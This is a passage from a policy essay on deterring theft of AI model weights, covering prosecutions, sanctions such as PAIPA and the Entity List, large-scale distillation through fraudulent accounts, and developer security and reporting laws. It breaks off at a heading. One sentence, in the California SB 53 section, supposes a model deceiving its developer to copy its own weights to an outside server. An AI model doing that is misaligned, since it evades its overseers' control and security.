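The best evidence that Chinese hacking declined comes from FireEye, the company that had bought Mandiant. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or in China's interests. The monthly number had fallen by about 90% in two years. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, and some of the fall may reflect hackers who had become harder to detect. But Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in early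 2018 that China's cyber espionage was still well below its level before the pledge.

The decline began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain all of it. The timing fits the indictments, but Xi was also tightening control of the army and pursuing officers for corruption, which would have discouraged them from hacking for private customers. FireEye named these reforms as a cause, alongside public exposure and pressure from the US government. The threat of sanctions came later and probably did more to bring about the pledge itself.

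The improvement, whatever its cause, did not last. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese hacking for commercial secrets had become more frequent and more sophisticated. That office had a reason to emphasise bad news because it was defending new tariffs on Chinese goods, but Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said the same month that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. By then much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were generally more careful. The pressure may therefore have changed who did the stealing more than how much the Chinese government wanted it done.

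### The Iranian hackers charged twice

Prosecutors tried the same approach against Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the first charges against Mabna's members in March 2018, in *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*. All nine defendants lived and worked in Iran, according to the indictment. Eight years later, the department added eight defendants and seven counts.

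The defendants allegedly sent deceptive emails to more than 100,000 professors around the world and got into about 8,000 accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026). They copied research for the Guard Corps and also sold it through two websites. One site let customers use a professor's account to log in to a university library.

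The $3.4 billion figure in the release is what American universities had spent to obtain and access the data, not what they lost. Much of the stolen data was journal articles and electronic books that thousands of subscribers could already read. This may be why prosecutors brought none of the 14 counts under the Economic Espionage Act and instead charged computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity theft.

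Most of the new charges apparently concern hacking before the first indictment in March 2018, so they are not good evidence that it failed to deter the group. The campaign against universities ran until "at least December 2017". The release cites the hacking of the television company HBO as an example of the group's continued efforts, but Higher Ed Dive reports that prosecutors had already charged one defendant over that hack in 2017.

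The remaining four counts accuse three men of a separate conspiracy against companies and at least two government bodies. The victims spent more than $20 million on investigation and repairs. The release gives no dates for this conspiracy, so it could be more recent. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring such charges, but that limit doesn't show that the conduct was recent, because a grand jury can return an indictment under seal long before anyone announces it.

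The security company Secureworks found clearer evidence that Mabna carried on. It linked new phishing attacks on universities to the group in August 2018, five months after the first indictment, and again in 2019. The defendants have little reason to fear arrest at home, especially as the United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026. The State Department is offering up to $10 million for information on the whereabouts of five of them.

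### The dispute over indictments

In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), the law scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams concluded that indicting Chinese hackers had failed by the government's own standard. Officials had said that the charges would deter theft, but the theft had continued. They thought the punishments were trivial compared with what China gained, and warned that repeatedly charging people the United States could not arrest might make the country look weak.

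Officials answer that a trial is only one purpose of an indictment. Rosenstein said of the 2018 case, in *Deputy Attorney General Rosenstein Delivers Remarks Announcing Nine Iranians Charged*, that the defendants could now face arrest and extradition in more than 100 countries, and he argued that publicity would make it harder for Mabna to do business. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Mabna the same day, and other governments can cite detailed charges when they impose their own. Indictments also describe how intruders got in, so other possible victims can check their own systems.

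These benefits are mostly modest. An AI developer that learns from an indictment how hackers entered a competitor's network can close the same gap in its own, which may protect the next model. But this doesn't help with the model already stolen, and the hackers can also read the indictment and change their methods. The government could also publish much of this information without charging anyone.

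The travel restriction is easier to test because some hackers do travel. American agents arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese supplier of malware, when he landed in Los Angeles in 2017. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, which accuses him of stealing COVID-19 vaccine research for Chinese state security. He is presumed innocent. Italy extradited him in April 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

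Prosecutors had kept the charges against Xu Zewei sealed until his arrest, which is in tension with the officials' argument. Publishing an indictment alerts other victims but also gives the hacker a reason to stay at home, so prosecutors who hope to arrest him may have to keep the charges secret for years. Sealing the charges is usually the better choice if he is likely to travel to a friendly country. Prosecutors lose little by publishing charges against an army officer who needs permission to leave China.

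Indictments also encourage other states to make similar accusations against Americans. In April 2025 the police in Harbin said they were seeking three people they described as National Security Agency hackers. American officials who have worked in intelligence may now need to think about where they travel. That risk is harder to justify because the American charges have not permanently reduced theft. On the evidence from China and Iran, Goldsmith and Williams are right to doubt that indictments deter states. Officials who defend indictments have a better case that they deter individuals, at least those who want to travel abroad.

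### Xu Yanjun's trip to Belgium

The case of Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer with no known relation to Xu Zewei, shows what can happen when a spy travels abroad. He wanted GE Aviation's technology for making jet-engine fan blades from composite materials. In 2017 he arranged for a GE engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, then began asking the engineer for technical information.

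The FBI found out and persuaded the engineer to help. Under its direction, he sent Xu a list, edited by GE, of the files on his work laptop. Xu asked him to bring the laptop to a meeting in Europe so that Xu could copy its files. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018, and Belgium extradited him that October. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in 2021 of attempting and conspiring to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

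Nearly every step that usually fails succeeded in this case. The engineer's messages identified Xu, and prosecutors could show them to a jury without revealing a secret source. Xu traveled to a country that had an extradition treaty with the United States. He also had to meet an insider, which a hacker doesn't need to do. The FBI acted before he had the laptop, so the investigation protected much of the technology and also led to his punishment. A developer that reported a foreign approach to one of its engineers could give the FBI a similar opportunity before any weights were stolen.

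But Xu did not serve his full sentence. In November 2024, less than seven years after his arrest, the United States released him in exchange for Americans held in China. A state that wants its officer back can arrest foreigners and trade them for him. The earlier calculation therefore probably overstates the hacker's expected punishment, because he would have some hope of early release.

### Why the United States could convict Huawei

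On 24 November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets and bank fraud, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). The alleged victims included Cisco, Motorola and T-Mobile. Prosecutors said Huawei had sold routers containing source code copied from a competitor, and that one of its workers had removed a robotic arm from a competitor's laboratory so it could be photographed and measured.

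U.S. courts could reach Huawei because it had built a business in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) lists two American subsidiaries among the companies convicted with it. Huawei also dealt with international banks and had a reputation to defend with customers around the world. It sent lawyers to fight the case, as companies with interests abroad usually do.

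No individual stood trial. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at the request of the United States, but she went home in 2021 in a deal that also freed two Canadians held in China. A company is harder to exchange for prisoners, and its American assets cannot leave the country the way a person can.

Huawei's conviction came almost eight years after the first charges and more than two decades after some of the copying. The company plans to appeal. The judge will sentence it in September 2027, and the penalties could run to billions of dollars. A $2 billion fine, for example, would be less than 2% of Huawei's 2024 revenue of about 860 billion yuan (nearly $120 billion). American prosecutors may also struggle to collect more than Huawei is willing to pay, since the company has lost much of its American business to earlier restrictions.

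The table compares Huawei's case with the others.

| Defendants | Tie to a foreign state | What the United States could reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Chinese army officers | Serving officers | Nothing | No known arrests |
| 17 Mabna defendants | Alleged contractors for the Guard Corps | Nothing | None in custody when charged in August 2026 |
| Pangang companies | State-owned | Their American lawyers, for service of the summons | Charges dismissed in 2026 |
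| Xu Yanjun | Intelligence officer | Xu himself, in Belgium | 20-year sentence, but released in 2024 |
| Huawei | None that the trade-secret charge required | Subsidiaries and business interests | Convicted, and planning to appeal |

### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Huawei's conviction does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the thefts. Prosecutors charged Huawei with conspiring to steal trade secrets rather than with economic espionage, and they described it as trying to get ahead of its competitors. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering, the charge prosecutors had used to portray it as a criminal enterprise. Huawei's lawyer said the case rested on isolated acts by a few of the company's more than 200,000 employees.

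Some American officials think the distinction between Chinese companies and the Chinese state matters little in practice. They point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The law is a good reason to worry about what might happen to weights once a Chinese company has them, since the company could probably not refuse a request from state security. But it is poor evidence that the state was behind the original theft, because managers at Chinese companies can steal for the same reasons as managers at American ones. The judge who acquitted Linwei Ding of economic espionage required proof of more than a Chinese connection.

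The distinction also affects which charge is likely to succeed. Suppose a Chinese AI company with customers in the United States hires an engineer who brings a competitor's weights. If the company knew the weights were stolen, prosecutors could charge it with theft of trade secrets and threaten its American revenue. Adding a charge of economic espionage would probably not be worth the risk unless they also had a contract or a message from a ministry.

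## Sanctions and trade blacklists against those who benefit

The US government can punish a foreign company for theft without charging it, by forbidding Americans to do business with it. Officials don't have to convince a jury or take anyone into custody, the steps at which cases against foreign hackers usually fail. They can also punish someone who never touched the stolen file, such as a company that used it or an investor who paid for the work. In October 2026 the State Department imposed such a ban on Linwei Ding's start-up, two months after a judge acquitted him of economic espionage.

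### How PAIPA works

The U.S. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (PAIPA) became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress, at least once a year, the foreign people and companies involved in serious thefts of American trade secrets, and then to impose sanctions on them. In practice, the State Department has made these decisions so far.

The president must first find that a foreign person knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a "significant theft" of an American owner's trade secrets on or after the day the Act became law. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person "should have known". A company that hired a competitor's engineer and never asked where his files came from could therefore meet this test, even though it would not be guilty of a crime under section 1832. The Act also covers anyone who significantly supported the theft, companies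 that the thief controls, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. The president's report must assess whether those executives and directors took part, but they can face sanctions even if they did not.

The theft must also be reasonably likely to result in, or have materially contributed to, a "significant threat" to the national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability of the United States. The Act does not define this threshold. The law firm Steptoe expects officials to interpret it broadly enough to include AI, and the theft of a frontier model's weights would be one of the easier cases. Theft of confidential safety data is harder to bring under the Act, because PAIPA uses the criminal law's definition of a trade secret, which a list of attacks on a model may not meet.

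If a company meets both tests, the president must impose at least five of twelve penalties. He can freeze its property in the United States, put it on the Entity List, stop American banks from lending it more than $10 million a year, and block its bank transfers and currency trades. He can also bar Americans from buying significant amounts of its shares or debt, and refuse visas to its officers. If an individual meets the tests, the Act requires the president both to freeze the person's property and to bar them from entering the country.

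PAIPA does not authorize a ban on importing goods. An owner can instead ask the US International Trade Commission to exclude products made with stolen secrets. This usually takes 16 to 18 months, according to The National Law Review. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent over the internet. The commission therefore probably could not stop a foreign company from selling online access to a stolen model.

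The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest if he tells Congress why within 15 days. The section expires on 5 January 2030 unless Congress renews it. It does not provide for a trial, hearing or warning before sanctions are imposed. A company can ask for the sanctions to be lifted afterwards or sue the government. However, courts usually defer to the president's judgment on national security, and officials can show a judge classified evidence that the company never sees.

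### The cyber order and the Entity List

Two older powers overlap with PAIPA.

| Power | What officials must find | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIPA | Knowing theft or benefit, and a significant threat | At least five penalties for a company | Needs a trade secret, and expires in 2030 |
| Executive Order 13694 | Significant malicious cyber activity, or knowing use of secrets stolen that way | Freezes property and bans dealings with Americans | The theft must be cyber-enabled |
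| Entity List | Activity against US security or foreign policy interests | Suppliers need an export licence | Leaves the company's money and sales alone |

President Obama issued Executive Order 13694 in April 2015, which made the threat of sanctions before his agreement with Xi that September more credible. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces the order. Steptoe points out that the order requires a cyber-enabled theft, whereas PAIPA applies however the thief got the secret. The difference matters little for weights, which nobody can take without a computer, but PAIPA would better fit the theft of a recording of a confidential meeting.

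The order's main advantage is that officials don't have to report to Congress or choose five penalties. The U.S. Treasury Department used it against Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that had allegedly employed numerous hackers backed by China. Officials did not have to connect the company itself to a particular theft, because its majority owner, Zhou Shuai, was already subject to the order. Even so, Steptoe says earlier administrations rarely used either this order or PAIPA against trade-secret theft.

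The Commerce Department runs the Entity List. A committee from several departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. According to CyberScoop, a listing imposes extra licence requirements on exports, re-exports and transfers to the company, and limits the exceptions it can use. Officials can list a company without finding that anyone stole a trade secret. Being refused a licence can harm a company that depends on American chips or software more than having its bank account frozen.

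### Operation Zero

PAIPA went unused for three years, and its first target was Russian. According to Mondaq, the act's sponsor, Senator Chris Van Hollen, said when it passed that he had China in mind.

On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company better known as Operation Zero. It buys and sells exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to break into a device. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the company had acquired at least eight tools made exclusively for the US government and some of its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had been a general manager at an American defence contractor, sold them for cryptocurrency. A federal court in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison on the day of the sanctions.

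The State Department also sanctioned Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and Special Technology Services, a company he had set up in Dubai. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) says officials thought the Dubai company was partly a way around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. From the sanctions available under PAIPA, the department chose a property freeze, a limit on loans, and bans on currency trades, bank transfers and American investment. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) shows that the Treasury listed the same three targets under the cyber order, along with three people and one company that the State Department had not named under PAIPA.

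It seems right that a court dealt with Williams and a sanctions office dealt with his customer. Williams was within reach of American courts and had pleaded guilty, so the facts of the theft were not in doubt. His customer was in Russia, where no American court could try it. The same approach would work against an engineer who sold a model's weights to a foreign broker, if investigators could trace the sale.

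The listing will likely have a modest effect on Operation Zero itself, because a broker that advertises to the Russian government probably had few assets in the United States to freeze. The listing also carries a warning of secondary sanctions, so a foreign bank that deals with the company risks penalties too. That risk may hurt the Dubai company more than the freeze does, since banks in the Gulf have American business to protect.

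### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

In a second round on 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, together with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. According to the Associated Press, the department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft after 5 January 2023. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for a share of the company.

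By then the government had lost its economic espionage case against Ding and was appealing. The sanctions are consistent with the acquittal because PAIPA requires no link to a foreign government. The surviving theft convictions rested partly on Ding's intent to benefit Zhisuan, which is close to PAIPA's first test, so the State Department could act on what prosecutors had proved.

The Act's other requirements fit Ding's case less well. Most of the period in which he uploaded Google's files came before the Act existed, so the department would have to rely on the uploads from January to April 2023, or on the files he downloaded that December. It also had to find a significant threat to the United States, although Judge Chhabria had reportedly found that Ding never built a product with the files. Officials may know more than the court did, but if they do not, the threshold for a "significant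 threat" is lower than the phrase suggests.

Ding himself is not a possible target. PAIPA applies only to foreign persons, and it counts permanent residents such as Ding as American.

The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, said nobody had contacted it beforehand, and expected to get the sanctions lifted through "candid communication". The incubator has much more to lose than Zhisuan. Its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive, and it grew out of the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme. It has backed the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, both of which are considering share listings in Hong Kong. A freeze normally extends to companies that are at least half owned by a sanctioned party. Incubators usually take small stakes, so these two companies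 are probably not affected directly, though American investors may still avoid them.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and urged the United States to correct its mistake. It said China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, and promised "necessary measures" without describing them.

### What a blacklist and a trial did to Fujian Jinhua

It is too early to measure the effect of either round. Fujian Jinhua is a better test because the United States both blacklisted and prosecuted it. The company was building a memory chip plant worth more than $5 billion, using technology from its Taiwanese partner UMC. The American chipmaker Micron said that technology was stolen.

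The Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List at the end of October 2018, and prosecutors announced charges days later. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers almost immediately, UMC suspended its work on the project, and within months the plan for mass production had collapsed. The trial ended in an acquittal in February 2024, more than five years later. Fujian Jinhua paid no fine, but the verdict did not remove it from the Entity List.

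The comparison makes the blacklist look somewhat more effective than it was. The charges came in the same week as the listing and Micron was already suing, so UMC had other reasons to withdraw. Commerce had also justified the listing by the danger that a subsidised competitor posed to American companies making chips for military systems, not just by the theft. Still, the equipment makers left because they needed licences they did not have, and a criminal charge alone probably could not have made them leave so fast.

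Fujian Jinhua was unusually vulnerable to a listing because only a few companies make the machines it needed, and several of the most important are American. A Chinese AI company that has stolen finished weights needs chips to run them, but the United States already restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, so a listing would cut off less of what the company needs. Some restricted chips also still reach China. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from an American think tank, cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

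Blacklisting one company does not necessarily stop its industry. ChangXin Memory Technologies, another Chinese firm, became the large memory-chip maker that Fujian Jinhua had hoped to be.

### Whether distillation is theft

A company that distils a closed model collects its answers to a very large number of questions, often asked through many accounts, without obtaining its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about competitors who do it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

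To call this misappropriation, Anthropic would first have to say what the secret was. It gives answers to anyone who asks, so a single answer is not secret. The weights are secret, but the copying company ends up with different ones. The most promising argument is that the answers are secret when taken together. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), Compulife offered free life-insurance quotes on a public website, drawn from a confidential database, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. But Compulife's database existed before the competitor copied from it, whereas a model generates its answers on request, and collecting them yields only an approximation of how the model behaves.

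The developer would also have to show improper means. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839, misrepresentation is an improper means and reverse engineering is not. Opening accounts under false names to get around a ban on Chinese customers is misrepresentation. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a competing model on the answers has broken the terms of use, but probably nothing more. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that reverse engineering did not become improper just because the software licence prohibited it.

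Large-scale copying through fake accounts could therefore be misappropriation, while copying through an honest account is most likely a breach of contract. No American court is known to have decided either question for an AI model. For the fake accounts, prosecutors might do better with wire fraud, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that lying to get someone into a deal can be fraud even if the liar did not intend the victim to lose money. Prosecutors would still have to get the defendants out of China.

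PAIPA's sanctions can apply to distillation only if it is the theft of a trade secret. Officials could still use the Entity List if they thought the copying harmed national security, whatever its correct legal name. The Straits Times reports that the House committee on China wants the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage" and to consider blacklisting the three companies that Anthropic accused. Congress can tell officials to treat distillation that way, but this would not settle how a court should classify it.

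### NSTM-4 and the September statement

On 23 April 2026, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, claiming that foreign entities, mostly in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The office promises to share what the government knows with American developers, help them coordinate, work out good defences with them, and "explore a range of measures" against the people responsible. It also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses.

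The last promise is the only one that threatens the copiers, and it commits the government to very little. IAPS complains that the memorandum does not name the legal power the government would use and ignores the chips on which copiers train their models, including chips they rent abroad. A day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three Chinese companies, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

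Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*, report that in September American law enforcement and intelligence officials publicly accused Chinese companies of copying US developers' intellectual property through distillation. A public accusation may discourage foreign customers and partners, but it does not freeze assets or stop exports. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

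Developers have meanwhile made copying harder. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which copiers had allegedly done to extract the model's reasoning. Such defences work the same way whether or not the copying company does business in America, though a patient copier can still learn from ordinary answers.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

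Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Just Security says Congress might attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill.

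The bill largely avoids the trade-secret question by defining a new wrong, the "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authority to build or improve another model, in one of three ways:

- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- breaking terms of use that prohibit training other models on the answers.

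Officials may infer a suspected copier's purpose from circumstances, such as a burst of coordinated questions while it was developing its own model. Within 180 days, the government would have to assess which foreign entities have carried out such attacks and who sells them fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of attackers. A committee would vote on adding offenders, and companies they own at least half of, to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property.

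As introduced, the bill required the Entity List vote only for attacks after the first assessment. A company that stopped copying by then could avoid the vote, although the president could still freeze its assets for earlier copying. Just Security prefers optional sanctions for a similar reason. The president can then offer to withhold them if a company closes its fake accounts and promises to stop. This is a sensible bargaining strategy, but copiers may conclude that nothing will happen to them, and the record since April gives them some grounds to think so.

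In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the bill but wants four changes. First, the bill would stop relying on terms of use, which companies write themselves and change often, and would instead require both account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. Second, the government would publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names. Third, she wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. Fourth, she wants an explanation of how the government's own training of AI models fits with the rules.

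Her objection to the definition is strong, because the bill's "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, even one with no ties to China or Russia. As introduced, the bill could put a French university laboratory on a public list of attackers for breaking a clause in a developer's terms, even if the laboratory had used its own name and paid for every question.

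IAPS wants to toughen the bill by barring federal agencies from using models made by listed companies, letting agencies share developers' reports with one another, and having the government examine whether competition law stops developers from sharing warnings. Its most important proposal is to deem extraction connected with significant theft of trade secrets, which would help bring it within PAIPA. This would settle by statute a question that courts have not answered. Combined with the bill's current definition, it would also make some breaches of contract grounds for freezing a company's assets, so the proposal makes more sense if Congress also adopts Maldonado's narrower definition.

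A milder alternative, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. According to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them. This would help developers defend themselves but would add no penalty for a company that still managed to copy a model.

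### Companies that have little to lose

Sanctions are more likely to be carried out than a prison sentence because they require fewer steps. In an example with invented numbers, the owner has a 0.5 chance of detecting a theft, investigators then have a 0.4 chance of identifying the company that benefited, and the government then has a 0.3 chance of imposing sanctions. The combined chance is 0.06, about 28 times the chance of punishing the individual hacker in the earlier example.

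Sanctions are a stronger deterrent for companies that rely more on American suppliers, investors and customers. If sanctions would cost a company $1 billion in lost supplies, investment and sales, its expected loss is $60 million. A company that sells only in China and already uses Chinese chips might lose $50 million, for an expected loss of $3 million. If the stolen weights would bring either company $40 million in extra profit, the deterrence condition holds only for the first. The threat is weaker still for an intelligence ministry, which has no American investors or customers.

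A company can also reduce its exposure after it is blacklisted. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that former executives of Sugon, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2019, formed a new company called Nettrix with Sugon's technology and customers. Nettrix kept buying from American suppliers until the Commerce Department listed it too, in March 2025. After Commerce blacklisted the server maker Inspur in 2023, Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that six of those subsidiaries were not listed until the same round as Nettrix. In September 2025 Commerce extended the list automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but within weeks it suspended this rule as part of a trade truce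 with China, and the suspension was due to last until November 2026. Even in force, the rule would not cover a company like Nettrix if its founders owned it themselves.

Copied abilities are even harder to contain. Just Security cites research suggesting that once one Chinese laboratory has distilled an American model and released its own weights, others build on the release. Sanctions on the first laboratory then don't stop the others. Sanctions may also burden Americans. US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would need to know whether they could keep using them, and cloud providers would have to check their customers against the list.

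### Retaliation and mistakes

China can answer sanctions with its own. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies to nearly 200 (Faegre Drinker, *The Intel Report*, 2026). China then barred exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including military drone makers and firms involved in rare-earth mining (Morning Star, *China hits back at US sanctions on its tech companies*). It also restricted government purchases from designated American companies (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026).

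Retaliation often hurts companies that did not ask for protection. A drone maker that loses its supply of Chinese parts has no stake in who copied an AI model, and has good reason to ask Washington to hold back next time. Steptoe's *China Imposes Export Bans on European Companies in Retaliation Against EU Sanctions* makes the same point about Europe, where Chinese export bans could weaken support for further trade measures. Such pressure lowers the 0.3 chance of government action in the calculation above, most of all for large companies whose listing would provoke Beijing.

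Without a hearing, officials can also punish the wrong company. If MiraclePlus never invested in Zhisuan, as it says, the State Department has damaged the incubator and its three affiliates over a fact that a few bank records could have settled. MiraclePlus could have demanded those records and questioned the witnesses in a criminal trial, but under PAIPA it has to persuade the officials who sanctioned it that they made a mistake.

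Courts sometimes correct such mistakes. In January 2021 the Pentagon named the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, relying partly on an award that the Chinese state had given its founder. Xiaomi sued, and two months later a federal judge blocked the designation because the evidence was too weak. The Pentagon dropped it that May. But Xiaomi could afford good American lawyers, and a small start-up in Shanghai would probably have given up. The case also involved a different law from PAIPA.

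Mistaken sanctions are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If a foreign investor thinks the United States might sanction it whatever it does, it has less reason to ask a founder where his technology came from. Maldonado's proposal for a public summary of the evidence would help, and it could apply to PAIPA as easily as to the new bill. Officials could keep their sources secret and still say what they believe a company did, which would give the company a specific claim to disprove. Warning companies before imposing sanctions would help innocent ones even more, but it would also give guilty ones time to move their money.

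## Duties on developers to guard weights and report theft

Sanctions and prosecutions come after a theft, when the thief may already be running the model. A government can also require the developer to protect the weights and report any theft quickly. This duty is easier to enforce than a ban on theft because the regulator knows who the developer is and where to find it. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most initiatives to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

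The table compares three laws and one American bill.

| Law | Must the developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Normal deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes under the code, less clearly under the Act | 5 days | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
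| New York, RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | 72 hours | Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day |

### The European duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine violators a year later.

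The Act does not define "adequate". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers voluntary guidance. Each signatory states which attackers it means to keep out, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that this "Security Goal" determines which protections are appropriate. An earlier draft made RAND's third security level the minimum, but the final code names no level. According to ASIS International, the code's measures include background checks, limits on copying the weights and control of physical access. A model is exempt if a more capable one is free to download, since stealing the less capable model would add little danger.

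According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer that follows the code complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show another way that its security is adequate.

Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft that has not yet caused such harm might not qualify. The code is stricter. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it sets a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the developer's systems, and ten days for a death. Because the code lists the two separately, a signatory should report a theft even if it has caused no such harm. A developer that has not signed could argue that only the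 Act's definition binds it. Signatories also have some room to argue because, according to Latham & Watkins, the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

### The injury requirement in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they protect "unreleased model weights" from transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a required level of security, but the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. For example, if a company promises that no employee can copy the weights alone, and an employee does, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. A violation is much harder to prove when the company has promised only to follow good industry practice, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

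The reporting duty has a more serious gap. SB 53 lists unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Any injury from a theft would come later, when someone used the model in an attack, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved. The bill shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only for events that already count as reportable incidents. Read literally, the bill would allow a developer that discovered a terrorist group had its weights to keep quiet until someone was hurt.

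SB 53 separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report a model that used deception to copy its own weights to an outside server, even if nobody was hurt, though it would not have to report an engineer who did the same thing.

The definition in the California bill's whistleblower chapter is wider and also covers weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property. It helps determine which employees the chapter protects but does not expand what the company must report.

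The 2025 version of New York's law required developers to report an unauthorised disclosure of weights that increased the risk of critical harm, according to Alston & Bird. The Assembly's text of the 2026 amendment to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead has the same injury requirement as California's law. The amendment also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, but the deadline achieves little if the duty to report almost never applies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

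### The FRONTIER bill

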